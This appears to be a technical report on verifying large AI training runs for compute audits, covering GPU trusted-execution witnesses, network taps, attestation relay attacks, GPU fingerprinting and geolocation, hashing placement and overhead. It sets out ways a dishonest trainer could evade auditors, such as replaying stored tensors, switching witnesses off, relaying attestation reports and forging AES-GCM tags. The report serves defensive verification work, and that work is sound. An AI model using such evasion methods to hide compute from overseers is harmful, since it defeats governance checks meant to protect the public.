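A trainer that invents a run publishes commitments for work its declared GPUs never did. The witness would expose a crude attempt, because the commitments would have no matching entries in the record. It would not detect a playback, in which the trainer computes the declared run elsewhere and has the declared GPUs send each other the stored tensors on schedule. Every hash would match, because the record covers what the GPUs exchanged and not the arithmetic that produced it. But playing back a million tokens would take about 17 terabytes of data, spread over the nodes that hold one copy of the model, based on the earlier figure of 34 gigabytes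 of summed tensors per 2,048 tokens for Llama 3.1 405B. An auditor who monitors the cables might notice that much data coming in.

The trainer could also do a real run on the declared GPUs but depart from what it declared, for example to stay under a compute threshold. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues work through the main ways of doing this. If the layers are wider than declared, the weight matrices have the wrong shape, and opening a challenged weight in the genesis proof fails. If there are more layers than declared, the last declared layer no longer feeds the final error, so the gradient committed there is wrong. If the trainer uses α times as much data as it committed to, a fraction 1 − 1/α of the steps draw on uncommitted text. The probability that Q random checks of the inputs find at least one such step is

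P = 1 − α^(−Q).

Two checks are enough to catch tenfold extra data with 99% probability, while a 10% excess takes 49.

These checks assume that the committed values came from the actual run. An ideal witness inside the node would provide evidence of this. It would also count the extra allreduces from undeclared layers within one node, which might not show up on the cables. Small alterations are harder to judge, because GPUs occasionally produce wrong bits without reporting an error. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B would have roughly 100 to 1,000 such events. If re-execution gives a different value at one point, the auditor cannot tell from that alone whether a faulty chip or a dishonest trainer caused it. They list distinguishing the two as an open problem.

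A GPU witness would help most with detecting extra work in the same node. An undeclared job that splits its matrices across GPUs would add collectives beyond those the declared run needs. But a job that fits on one GPU needs no collectives. Eight GPUs could each run a separate copy of a mid-sized model, for instance to generate training text for an undeclared model. GPUs can also exchange data through the guest's memory, which is slower than NVLink but bypasses it.

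A witness on the declared GPUs cannot detect work on undeclared GPUs, and it records nothing while it is off. The host can change a GPU's confidential mode with a reset, so a trainer could turn the mode off overnight, train something else, and turn it back on in the morning. The auditor would find a gap, provided the numbering of entries survives a reset, and would then have to decide whether it reflects hidden work or an innocent cause such as hardware failure. If the auditor tolerates gaps of up to 5% of the time on a cluster capable of 10^26 operations over the period, the trainer could do up to 5 × 10^24 unrecorded operations.

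The trainer could send evidence from another machine, and a nonce alone would not prevent this. With a register of GPU identity keys, the auditor could reject reports from unlisted chips, but could not tell whether a listed chip is in the node under audit.

### Who controls the witness?

Whether a witness is independent of the trainer is really several questions, and a device can do well on some and badly on others.

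| Question | Auditor's tap | Attested network card | GPU TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who designs it? | Auditor, or an open project | Card maker | GPU maker |
| Who makes it? | A supplier the auditor chooses | Card maker and its suppliers | GPU maker and its suppliers |
| Who writes and updates its code? | Auditor | Card maker; the trainer installs updates | GPU maker; the trainer installs updates |
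| Who issues its keys? | Unsettled; the trainer shares one secret key | Card maker | GPU maker |
| Who holds it physically? | It sits in the trainer's building, open to the auditor's inspection | Trainer | Trainer |
| Who can interrupt its reports? | Trainer | Trainer | Trainer |

The tap does best on design, manufacture and code, but nobody has yet built the open, verified version. The network card that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have in mind is NVIDIA's BlueField, whose software can already sign and attest. No one has yet specified how such a card would continuously stream its commitments or replace its keys, or how a compromised key would be revoked. If an auditor combined a BlueField card between nodes with an NVIDIA TEE inside them, both records would come from NVIDIA products.

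Even when a device does well on all six questions, interpreting its records can depend on the trainer. Software on the trainer's host assigns collectives to network connections at start-up. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that the tap or card publish its own record of this assignment, and that the auditor reject the run if it differs from the trainer's.

The trainer can interrupt all three witnesses, because each depends on the trainer for power and cooperation. A trainer that rents its machines has less control, since a cloud provider holds the hardware and might refuse to help it cheat. Otherwise, the auditor needs a rule for when a witness stops responding. For a version of the protocol that audits a run in consecutive windows, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose counting a missing or late response as non-compliance, never as a reason to draw a new sample. If the same rule applied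 to a GPU witness, every unexplained gap would mean a failed audit, so an honest trainer would have to keep the witness running as reliably as the training itself.

An independent tap also puts the trainer's weights and gradients at risk, because matching a tensor with the bytes on a cable requires a device the auditor chose to process those bytes unencrypted. The trainer would want to inspect the tap too, and to limit what it can send out. A TEE on the trainer's own GPU avoids this problem, so trainers may accept it more readily.

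### The tap's secret key

In the formal version of the protocol, the tap publishes a tag for each step t:

h_t = F_K(traffic_t),

where F is a keyed hash function and K is a secret that stays the same for the whole run. The key is there to protect the trainer. With an ordinary hash, an auditor who had narrowed the traffic down to a few possibilities could hash each one and look for a match. It might suspect, for example, that the trainer had started from a particular set of public weights. Without K, it cannot test the guess.

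The auditor therefore must not have K. The trainer shares K with the tap because it has to prove that its recomputed traffic produces the published tag. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues either make K a private input to the zero-knowledge proof or assume that the tap computes its tags correctly.

Anyone who holds K can compute a valid tag for traffic that never crossed a cable, so a tag is evidence only if the auditor knows that the tap produced it. The tap could sign its tags with a second key that the trainer never holds. The auditor would still have to rule out collusion and tampering, and the formal appendix does not cover a compromised tap or a change of keys during the run.

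Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues mention an upgrade, TAP-TEE, in which a TEE holds K or attests the tap's records. If the TEE held K, the trainer's staff would no longer handle it and could not simply compute false tags. But the auditor would have to trust the TEE's manufacturer, attestation, and resistance to side channels (leaks through things like timing or power use).

The upgrade does nothing for sampling. Leaving out small cryptographic terms, the chance that the auditor accepts a false run is at most the sum of five quantities:

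error ≤ e_commit + e_step + (1 − α)^k + e_proof + e_seed.

Here e_commit is the chance that the trainer opens a commitment to two different values, e_proof the chance of a false proof, e_seed the chance that the hidden sampling seed fails, and e_step the chance that the auditor samples a bad step but misses the fault in it. The middle term is the chance that the auditor samples no bad steps when it checks k steps and a fraction α of all steps are bad. For 1% bad steps and 1,000 samples, this is the earlier 4 in 100,000, which outweighs the other terms. Checking 2,000 steps would reduce it to about 2 × 10⁻⁹. Changing the custody of the key would not reduce it, because K does not appear in this term. A witness on the GPU would have the same limit. It would add outside records for values inside the node, but the auditor would still have to sample a step to find bad arithmetic in it.

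### Relayed reports

A relay attack needs no forged signature. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) described one in which an endpoint presents as its own the properties of another system under the attacker's control. Work published in 2026 showed that many current designs still allow this.

The work concerns attested TLS, which adds attestation to the protocol that secures web connections. Normally a server proves its name with a certificate from an outside authority and signs the opening exchange with the matching private key. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analyses designs in which the server instead sends attestation evidence and signs with a short-lived key. The client learns what software is running but not whose server it is on. If two machines run the same software, an attacker can divert the client to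 the wrong one and every check still passes. Slides from the open-source conference FOSDEM (2026) point out that the measurements do not cover the server's hostname, so the client could be connected to a server in a different data centre.

In a diversion, the machine that answers sends its own report. In a relay, it sends another machine's. One version works like this:

1. The attacker obtains the short-lived private key of a genuine TEE.
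2. A client connects to the attacker and sends a nonce.
3. The attacker forwards the nonce to the genuine TEE, which returns a fresh report containing the nonce and its public key.
4. The attacker passes the report on, signs the handshake with the stolen key, and runs its own Diffie–Hellman exchange with the client.
5. The client finds the report and signature valid, and encrypts its data for the attacker.

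*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Bu and colleagues, 2026), a draft submitted to the body that sets internet standards, examines seven ways of tying the report to the handshake. These use the client's nonces, the server's public key, a value derived early in the handshake, or combinations of these. The researchers modelled each in ProVerif, a program for formally analysing security protocols, and none prevented a relay. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* names Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast among the affected products. A third affected product, Cocos AI, has an entry for the flaw in the public vulnerability database, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10.

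Sardar and colleagues recommend attesting after the handshake, so that the report can include a value that both ends derive from the finished session's secrets. The attacker's session with the client has different secrets from its session with the TEE, so a report made for one fails in the other. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, propose another defence, TLSLatch. It attests that the server's share of the key exchange originated inside the protected virtual machine, and blocks outgoing traffic until that check succeeds.

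Sources disagree about how much the flaw matters. The draft stresses that the attack works without physical access. OffSeq's entry *CVE-2026-33697* says the attacker must first extract the short-lived key, through physical access or an advanced side-channel attack. Both can be true, since some side-channel attacks need only software. In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, Anjuna, which sells confidential-computing products, argues that the researchers broke a protocol construction, not the hardware or attestation itself. That seems right, and the proposed repair relies on the same hardware.

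But these points reassure a tenant more than an auditor. The trainer has the physical access that the attack might need. If the trainer also wrote the guest software, it may not need to extract the key, because its own program could output it. The auditor would have to review that program to rule this out.

Even after the connection is repaired, the trainer can more simply let the auditor connect to a genuine TEE in a different room from the GPUs that do the training. The trainer can then send that TEE's own report, with the connection correctly bound to it.

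### Tying a report to a chip and a place

The auditor could register each GPU's identity key during an inspection and accept reports only from registered chips. The fused keys make a registered GPU hard to imitate. But the auditor would still need a way to obtain the legitimate chip identities, a question raised in the draft by Sardar and colleagues. A trainer could also move registered GPUs after the inspection, or leave them in place running a small job while unregistered GPUs nearby do the real work.

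*TEE Anchor* (2026) ties a machine to an organisation. If that organisation is trustworthy and its premises rule out physical attacks, the client need not worry about being diverted to an attacker's hardware, and relay attacks that require physically extracting a key also fail. This works for a tenant who trusts a well-known cloud provider. In an audit, however, the trainer owns the machine, so proof of ownership shows only that it belongs to the party under suspicion. The scheme would be more useful if an independent data-centre operator vouched for the machines.

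*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) uses physical measurements instead of a maker's keys to identify a GPU. A small program measures how long each processing unit on the GPU takes to reach different regions of memory, and the resulting map of delays serves as a fingerprint. On one GPU under full load for six hours, the delays varied by a median of 0.09 clock cycles. The method also told two GPUs apart with 100% accuracy, but these were different products, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000. An auditor would need to tell apart GPUs of the same model, such as two H100s, and the researchers rely on earlier work for that case.

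For location, they time messages between the GPU's server and computers at known places. A signal in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of the speed of light, c. If the shortest round trip from a known place takes time ρ, the server must be within

r = ½ · ρ · ⅔c.

A round trip of 0.79 milliseconds puts the server within 79 kilometres of the measuring point. Alpay and Alpay combined measurements from 168 places to locate a B200 to within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre, and they rejected all 11 decoy locations. The operator cannot make a signal arrive early, so a short round trip shows that the server is near. A long one does not show that it is far away, because the operator can add delay.

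A trainer could forward the timing challenge to a machine at the declared site. Alpay and Alpay argue that the fingerprint prevents this, because the other machine would have the wrong map. That argument is weaker if the trainer controls the software that reports the measurements. The certificate contains hashes of the results but no signature from the chip, so the trainer might record a registered GPU's map and submit it from elsewhere. Running the probe inside an attested guest would make this harder, but the auditor would again depend on the makers' keys. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that an operator can also cut the power or refuse to run the probe.

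A radius of 44 kilometres may be enough to show which country a GPU is in, but it cannot distinguish two buildings on one site, let alone two nodes in a rack. Locating the GPU to within 100 metres would require a round trip of about a microsecond, which leaves almost no time for ordinary network equipment to respond.

To tie a report to a particular node, the auditor would probably need inspectors to register the chips, check the cabling and seal the case. Network records could strengthen that link. If the GPU witness hashes gradients that the node then sends out, the tap on the node's cables should record the same values. A trainer that relayed reports from a distant machine would also have to get that machine's output onto the right cable at the right time, by a route the auditor does not monitor.

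### Services whose operators own the hardware

Meta's Private Processing is a working service with a similar conflict of roles. It provides AI features for WhatsApp, such as message summaries, and runs them in confidential virtual machines so that Meta should be unable to read the messages. Meta runs the service and supplies the guest software, as a trainer would. The WhatsApp client on the user's phone checks the attestation report.

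Meta also had six consultants from the security firm Trail of Bits review the design, infrastructure and code in early 2025. They found 28 issues, including eight of high severity, and Meta addressed all of them before release, according to CyberInsider's *WhatsApp private inference pre-launch audit uncovered critical flaws* (2026).

*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes an attestation report that had contained neither a timestamp nor a random value from the client, so an attacker who broke into one TEE could have saved its report and keys and reused them indefinitely. The client now also enforces a minimum patch level. It reads the patch level from data signed by AMD, which compromised firmware cannot forge. The full report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing*, has an appendix on physical threats, including extraction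 of a chip's signing key.

The review did not settle whether a relay was possible. According to Sardar and colleagues, Meta's service ties its report to a nonce from the client's handshake, which is one of the seven methods that failed to prevent a relay. They add that commercial security reviews often omit formal analysis and can miss such flaws.

In June 2026 the certificate company DigiCert announced that it would act as a third-party root of trust for Google Cloud's confidential computing and attest independently to workloads and infrastructure (Help Net Security, *DigiCert brings independent trust validation to confidential computing environments*). Under a similar arrangement for a GPU witness, the maker would no longer be the only party issuing keys, but the trainer would still hold the machine and be able to switch it off. The value of the extra signature would depend on what the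 signer had inspected.

An auditor has less leverage than a WhatsApp user. The user's phone can refuse to send a message until the check succeeds, whereas a trainer already has its data and can start work without the auditor's approval. The user only needs to know that the message goes to one genuine TEE and nowhere else, so Meta's other servers don't matter, but the auditor needs a record that covers months of training and has to consider what the trainer's other machines were doing during that time.

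## How could a GPU record and sign the traffic inside a node?

Nobody appears to have published an implementation of a GPU witness, and only some of the parts needed to build one exist. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of hardware mechanisms for enforcing AI rules, concludes that attesting workloads with TEEs on AI accelerators still needs research and development. One reason it gives is that GPU TEEs could not span several GPUs, but they now can.

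The closest existing system, *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), records whole operations. It runs jobs such as fine-tuning in a confidential virtual machine on Intel TDX with an NVIDIA H100. Measured software in the virtual machine hashes each job's inputs and outputs and puts the hashes into the CPU's signed report, together with the requester's challenge and the GPU's attestation evidence. The overhead was below 11% for common operations. The system doesn't hash what GPUs send one another while a job runs, and its threat model excludes physical attacks such as swapping one GPU for another, which a trainer could easily carry out.

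### From a nonce to an opened value

Wherever the hashing happens, a witness has to do roughly the following.

1. **Start a session.** The auditor sends a fresh nonce to the node. Each GPU returns a report that covers the nonce, the witness's code and the identities of the other GPUs in the session.
2. **Create a signing key.** The witness generates a key pair that only it can use, and the attested data includes the public half.
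3. **Identify the collective.** The witness gives each collective the next number n from a counter and notes its type, number format, size and participants. The trainer's software adds the training step and layer.
4. **Hash the payload.** The witness computes a Merkle root over the blocks of the tensor that went in, and another for the tensor that came out.
5. **Chain and sign.** It computes c_n = H(c_(n−1) ‖ n ‖ description ‖ root in ‖ root out), and signs the latest value at the end of each training step. The trainer publishes the signed value.
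6. **Open samples.** Once the auditor has frozen the record and revealed its sampling seed, the trainer reruns the chosen steps and supplies the requested blocks with their Merkle paths.

The existing keys are unsuitable for signing the traffic record. Gu and colleagues observed NVIDIA's CUDA software fetching some of the PCIe session keys from the driver in the guest, so a trainer that controls the guest can get those keys too. The trainer can't get the GPU's attestation key, but the GPU uses that key only for attestation reports. A witness on the GPU would need a new key with a certificate from the attestation key. A witness in guest software could generate its own key and put a hash of the public key in the 64-byte field of the CPU's attestation report.

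The trainer supplies the step and layer labels, so they are only claims. The auditor can check them against the trainer's private specification, which lists every collective in a step, with its shape, number format, participants and order of addition. For Llama 3.1 405B, each small batch requires 504 allreduces, four in each of 126 layers. If the node ran no other collectives, entry 1,009 would have to be the first allreduce of the third batch. An undeclared collective would shift every later entry from its expected position.

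Attestation at start-up doesn't show when later entries were made. To date them, the auditor could send a new nonce every minute for the witness to hash into the chain. Each entry must then have been made after the auditor generated the nonce that precedes it and before the auditor received a signed value that covers it.

The block size affects how much computation later proofs take. The 67-megabyte activation tensor from Llama 3.1 405B makes 4,096 blocks of 16 kilobytes, so a Merkle path has 12 hashes. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measure the computation for a zero-knowledge proof in constraints, the elementary checks that make up the proof. For a one-gigabyte payload in the network record, they estimate that opening a value takes about 2 million constraints with 16-kilobyte blocks and 120 million with one-megabyte blocks. Hashing the entire payload again would take about 10^11 constraints.

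The trainer's commitments use the hash function Poseidon and the network record uses SHA-256, because Poseidon is efficient inside a proof but slow in hardware. In a proof, Poseidon takes about 75 constraints per basic operation and SHA-256 takes about 7,500, but SHA-256 maps directly onto simple circuits. A witness built into hardware would probably need SHA-256 as well.

The network tap uses a keyed hash to stop the auditor from testing guesses. A GPU witness could instead do this by mixing a random salt into each block. It would give the salt to the trainer, who needs it to open blocks later. Knowing the salt wouldn't help the trainer forge entries, because each published value also needs the witness's signature.

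In the existing protocol, each link in the public chain is a hash of the previous link, the trainer's commitments for the step, the tap's tag and the step number. If the hash also covered the GPU witness's latest c_n, the auditor could freeze both records with one signature.

### Four places to put the hashing

| | Kernel in measured guest software | NVIDIA firmware on the GPU | Link-encryption or copy hardware | NVSwitch |
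|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it sees | Whole tensors in GPU memory | Control commands, but not the bulk of tensor data | Every byte on NVLink (link hardware), or only assigned copies (copy engines) | Every byte between GPUs, in fragments |
| Who controls its code | Whoever builds the guest image; the auditor can review it | NVIDIA | NVIDIA | NVIDIA |
| How a trainer might bypass it | Use another route over NVLink, or swap the buffer after hashing | Use kernels that never ask the firmware to record | Send data through guest memory | Send data through guest memory |
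| Does today's product expose the interface? | Mostly | No | No | No |

**Guest software** is the only option that needs no new product from NVIDIA. The protocol already has the trainer's GPUs compute Merkle roots alongside training, and similar code could hash the buffers before and after each collective. The guest's measurement can include that code. In *C8s* (2026), a design for running confidential workloads on clusters, the launch measurement covers the firmware, operating-system kernel, initial files and user programs, and a combined node report adds the GPU's evidence.

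The hashing kernel shares the GPU with the training program, so that program could submit one buffer for hashing and send another, or change the buffer between hashing and sending. It could also write directly to another GPU's memory without calling the NCCL library. The auditor would therefore have to review the entire training program, or the guest image would have to stop programs from reaching NVLink by any other route. NVIDIA's profiling tools cannot help find stray kernels. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested a server with eight B200s and found that kernel tracing, like the performance counters, switches off in confidential mode.

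**GPU firmware.** NVIDIA normally ships the firmware for the GPU System Processor with its driver, so it could add a witness function without making a new chip. But the tensors in a collective don't pass through this processor, so it would be more useful for holding the signing key and the counter while another component does the hashing. Even then, the driver must not decide what gets recorded, because a trainer could modify it to leave out requests. The host might also drop or repeat requests by changing the unprotected queue pointers that Gu and colleagues found.

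A GPU could record traffic in its copy engines or its link hardware. The copy engines already contain encryption circuits, but they handle only the copies that software assigns to them. Collectives usually bypass them by running as kernels on the GPU's compute units, which read and write other GPUs' memory directly. Blackwell's link encryption covers that traffic too, so a hashing unit beside it, on the plaintext side, would be much harder for a program to avoid than one in the copy engines.

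A unit on the link records packets, which someone then has to match to tensors. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this an open problem for the network record, because NCCL's byte layout changes with its settings and a number can straddle two blocks. They suggest a modified NCCL with a documented format, a signed library that emits a standard copy of each payload, or a verifiable mode supported by NVIDIA. A GPU witness would need something similar.

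Packets may also arrive in a different order when the trainer reruns a step. Chantasantitam and colleagues had a related problem with training data, which programs read in random order, and solved it with an incremental multiset hash. In its simplest form, this hash is the sum of the items' separate hashes modulo a large number, so their order doesn't matter. If each item includes its position in the tensor, the total fixes the tensor's contents. But the trainer would have to hash the whole payload again to open one value.

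**NVSwitch** chips are separate from the GPUs and run none of the trainer's programs. In an eight-GPU H100 server, each GPU connects to all four switches, so a tensor's bytes may be spread over four records that the auditor has to combine. If link encryption runs from GPU to GPU, the switches can record only ciphertext, and the trainer would have to reproduce the encryption to match it with a tensor.

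### In-switch reduction

When one GPU copies a tensor to another, the sender's and receiver's digests should be equal, and the auditor can compare them without seeing the data. NVIDIA's switches can break this equality by doing arithmetic on the data. In a mode called NVLS, each GPU sends its partial result to the switch, which adds the partial results and sends the sum to all the GPUs. Each GPU then receives something different from what it sent, so the auditor can't confirm that the switch added correctly by simply comparing digests.

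Addition in a ring has a related problem. Each GPU adds its own part to a running total and passes it on, so the link from the third GPU to the fourth carries the sum of three contributions. No tensor in the trainer's commitments has that value, so the checker has to add the same three contributions to match it.

The order of addition matters because floating-point addition rounds at each step. BF16, a common format in training, keeps eight significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. Suppose three GPUs hold 256, 1 and 1. Adding from left to right gives 257, which rounds to 256, and adding the last 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two ones first gives 258. Both results follow the rounding rules, so without a record of the order, a checker cannot tell an honest result from a slightly altered one.

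Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore fix the order of addition in the specification. But they found that allreduces inside a node did not give repeatable results under NVLS above 128 megabytes. For Llama 3.1 405B, a batch of more than about 4,000 tokens would exceed that size. Because tensor parallelism always uses the same GPUs and message sizes, they propose a custom kernel for it that could add in a fixed order. Such a kernel could also hash the partial results as it reads them.

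Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks multicast, the switch function that sends one message to many GPUs. NVLS uses multicast, so confidential mode probably rules out in-switch reduction as well. That would make today's traffic simpler to record. It would also remove the method that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues rely on for repeatable results in sharded training, so the trainer would need a replacement before the auditor could check anything by re-execution.

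### Kernels that fuse communication with computation

Engineers often combine several operations in one kernel to avoid writing intermediate results to memory. Asad and Grunseid mention one that combines an allreduce with RMSNorm, which rescales a list of numbers by its typical size:

y = s / √(mean of s²).

Real versions also multiply by learned weights and add a tiny constant under the root. A fused kernel can add the partial results in the compute unit's registers, rescale their sum s immediately, and write only the result y to memory. A witness in guest software then has no buffer that contains s.

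Hashing y instead loses information. If s is (6, 8), its typical size is √50, or about 7.07, and y is roughly (0.85, 1.13). Since (3, 4) and every other positive multiple of (6, 8) give the same y, a digest of y can't show which sum produced it.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues face the same problem with fused attention kernels, which never write their largest intermediate tensors to memory. They commit to what enters and leaves the kernel and check everything in between as one operation. A witness could do the same for fused collectives by hashing each GPU's partial result before the kernel starts and y when it ends. But some kernels start sending the first part of a matrix product while still computing the rest, so the full partial result may never be in memory at once. The witness would then have to run inside the kernel and hash each piece as it leaves, or the trainer would have to give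 up that kind of fusion. A recorder on the link would still capture the bytes, but would again have to identify which piece of which tensor they were.

### Why an encryption tag is not a commitment

Signing the short tags that encryption hardware already computes for each message could replace hashing only if the tags work as commitments. Asad and Grunseid name AES-GCM as the cipher for PCIe copies. If NVLink encryption also uses it, its tags would not work as commitments against anyone who knows the key.

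AES-GCM encrypts a message into 16-byte blocks and computes the tag as a polynomial. For two ciphertext blocks C₁ and C₂, without extra data, the tag is

T = s ⊕ C₁·u³ ⊕ C₂·u² ⊕ L·u.

Here u is a secret block derived from the key, s is a mask derived from the key and the message's number, and L encodes the length. The symbol ⊕ means adding bit by bit without carrying, and the multiplication is a special one for 128-bit blocks. Without u, an attacker can't predict how a change to C₁ will affect T. With u, a trainer can add any difference D to C₁ and cancel its effect by adding D·u to C₂, because

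D·u³ ⊕ (D·u)·u² = 0.

The same thing happens with ordinary arithmetic modulo 101. If u is 3 and we leave out s and L, the tag is 27·C₁ + 9·C₂. The messages (5, 7) and (6, 4) then have the same tag, because 135 + 63 and 162 + 36 both equal 198, which leaves a remainder of 97 modulo 101. Anyone who knows u can work out that raising the first number by 1 and lowering the second by 3 keeps the tag the same.

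In a real tensor, the correcting block would turn eight BF16 numbers into nonsense, which might look suspicious. The trainer can hide the correction by spreading it across the lowest bits of a few hundred numbers. Matching the 128-bit tag means satisfying 128 linear equations, and those bits almost always allow a solution. A 67-megabyte activation tensor has more than 33 million numbers, so the trainer could replace it with a completely different tensor and make the new one match the tag with changes too small to notice.

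Keeping the key from the trainer would help only if the GPUs kept it secret until the trainer's Merkle roots were frozen, then revealed it. The checker could then compute the tag of the committed tensor and compare it with the signed tag from the link. For one message with a full 128-bit tag, a wrong tensor would pass with a probability of about the number of blocks divided by 2^128, or 2^−106 for 67 megabytes. If the trainer learned the key before its roots were frozen, the comparison would prove nothing. The checker would also have to process the whole message, and anyone who had captured the ciphertext could decrypt it with the revealed key. A collision-resistant hash would bind the trainer from the start because it has no key to protect.

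### One allreduce on two GPUs

Suppose a layer has the activations (3, 1). GPU 0 holds the first activation and its outgoing weights (2, 1), and computes the partial result 3·(2, 1) = (6, 3). GPU 1 holds the second activation and its outgoing weights (4, 5), and computes 1·(4, 5) = (4, 5). An allreduce adds the two partial results, and both GPUs receive (10, 8).

This example shows the seventh collective in training step 12. Each witness hashes the data its GPU sends into the collective and the data it gets back. The digests shown are invented and have four hexadecimal digits each, instead of the 64 in a real SHA-256 digest.

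| | Tensor in | Root in | Tensor out | Root out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU 0 | (6, 3) | 91d4 | (10, 8) | 5b2e |
| GPU 1 | (4, 5) | c860 | (10, 8) | 5b2e |

GPU 0's witness hashes its previous chain value together with the entry "step 12, collective 7, sum of two BF16 numbers, GPUs 0 and 1, in 91d4, out 5b2e". At the end of the step it signs the latest chain value, and GPU 1's witness does the same with its own. The auditor can already see that the two output roots agree, so both GPUs received the same sum, without having learned any of the numbers.

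After the record is frozen, the auditor's seed selects the second number in this collective. The trainer reruns the step and supplies 3 from GPU 0's input, 5 from GPU 1's input and 8 from the output, each with the neighbouring hash. The checker recomputes the roots, finds that they match the signed entries, and confirms that 3 + 5 = 8. To keep the numbers private, the trainer can do all this inside a zero-knowledge proof.

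If GPU 0 had put in (6, 4), the witness would have signed a different root, and the trainer could not have opened that root to 3. The record therefore shows which bytes entered and left the collective, in which order, and on which attested GPUs.

The signed record does not prove that GPU 0 should have sent 3. Suppose GPU 0 computes (6, 9), by mistake or on purpose. The allreduce gives (10, 14), both witnesses sign accurate entries, and the check on the sum passes because 9 + 5 = 14. The checker can find the error only by opening the committed activation and weight and seeing that 3·1 is 3, not 9. This requires the trainer to use the commitments and sampled proofs of the existing protocol, or the auditor to have some other way to repeat the work.

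*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) divides the work similarly. It aims to prove that a trainer applied differential privacy, a technique that limits what a model can reveal about any one record in its data. A CPU TEE keeps the model, the random numbers and the evidence, while an ordinary GPU outside the TEE computes the gradients. Because the GPU is untrusted, the TEE recomputes a random sample of its results. Chantasantitam and colleagues avoid recomputation by trusting the protected environment to run the measured program as written. An auditor could do the same for a training run, but would then depend on the guest software for the arithmetic as well as the record.

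### The smallest set of hardware functions

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave open what minimum hardware is needed, but the difficulties above suggest that four functions on each GPU would be enough to record the traffic.

1. **A recorder on every NVLink port.** It hashes all data in both directions, in plaintext, with a collision-resistant hash. It includes each block's destination address so that the trainer can match blocks to tensors. Software can mark where a collective begins and ends, but cannot make the recorder skip anything. A second recorder on the PCIe port would cover data that GPUs exchange through guest memory.
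2. **A register that software can extend but not overwrite.** The recorder replaces the register's value c with H(c ‖ new digest). Deleting or changing an earlier entry would then change every later value.
3. **A counter that never goes back, even after a reset.** It numbers sessions and entries. If the recorder falls behind, it either holds up the traffic or adds a signed entry that shows the gap.
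4. **A restricted signing key.** The GPU creates the key for each session and certifies it with the attestation key. The key signs only the register, the counter and the auditor's latest nonce, so the trainer cannot use it on invented records.

The guest could keep the list of block digests and later show that the signed value can be computed from it. The list takes about 131 kilobytes for a 67-megabyte tensor with 16-kilobyte blocks. The hardware would not have to store tensors, interpret layers or build Merkle trees.

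NVIDIA might be able to add the signing key through firmware, since its GPUs already derive and certify an attestation key. The counter needs storage that the trainer can't restore to an earlier state. According to Gu and colleagues, the GPU can keep its confidential-mode setting in an attached memory chip. A trainer with physical access might copy such a chip and later write the old contents back, so the counter would be safer on the GPU itself. The recorder almost certainly needs new circuits. With all four functions on the GPU, the guest would only carry messages between the GPU and the auditor, and the record would no longer depend on the CPU's TEE.

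## Could the witness keep up with training, and what would it cost?

A witness has to hash tensors as fast as the GPUs exchange them, or the GPUs will have to wait. Nobody has measured whether it can keep up, but published hashing speeds and the layout of a real run allow an estimate. Repeatable arithmetic, which re-execution requires, and the GPU's confidential mode would also add overhead. Researchers have measured some of the overhead from each.

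### The load from Llama 3.1 405B

Meta's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives enough detail to compare the traffic inside a node with the computing time. The traffic is the earlier 34 GB of summed tensors for a microbatch of 2,048 tokens (the part of a batch that passes through the machines together):

(2,048 × 16,384 × 2 bytes) × 504 ≈ 67 MB × 504 ≈ 34 GB.

Here 16,384 is the number of values per token, at two bytes each, and 504 is the number of allreduces. The total counts each summed tensor once, however many GPUs receive it.

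Training takes about six operations per weight per token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. The microbatch therefore needs 6 × 405 billion × 2,048, or about 5 × 10^15 operations. Meta reports 400 trillion operations per second per GPU on 16,384 H100s, a figure that already reflects time lost to communication. At that rate, eight GPUs would need about 1.6 seconds.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that an H100 can hash 80 to 120 gigabytes per second (GB/s) alongside training. At that rate, one GPU would take 0.3 to 0.4 seconds to hash 34 GB, or 18% to 27% of the computing time.

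Eight H100s cannot hold this model, because its weights take 810 GB and the GPUs have 640 GB of memory in total. Meta spread each copy over 16 nodes with about eight layers each. Each node therefore handles 32 allreduces, or 2.1 GB of summed tensors, in about 97 milliseconds. Meta trained on sequences of 8,192 tokens, which makes the tensors and the computing time four times as large. Neither the split across nodes nor the longer sequences affect the ratio of hashing to computing.

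### Inputs, outputs and samples

The 34 GB figure includes only one tensor per allreduce, but an allreduce on eight GPUs has eight different inputs. All eight GPUs receive the same sum, so each could hash one eighth of it. They can't divide the inputs this way, because each input exists on only one GPU, which has to hash all of it.

| What each GPU hashes | Data per microbatch | Hashing time | Share of the 97 ms |
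|---|---|---|---|
| One eighth of each output | 0.27 GB | 2–3 ms | 2–3% |
| Its whole input | 2.1 GB | 18–27 ms | 18–28% |
| Its whole input and the whole output | 4.3 GB | 36–54 ms | 37–55% |
| The same, for a random 5% of collectives | 0.21 GB | 2–3 ms | 2–3% |

The table's figures are calculated from the estimated hashing speed, not measured. The last column would be the slowdown only if training stopped during hashing. Hashing can run at the same time as training, but the two compete for the GPU's compute units. Dividing up the outputs prevents the auditor from confirming that every GPU received the same sum.

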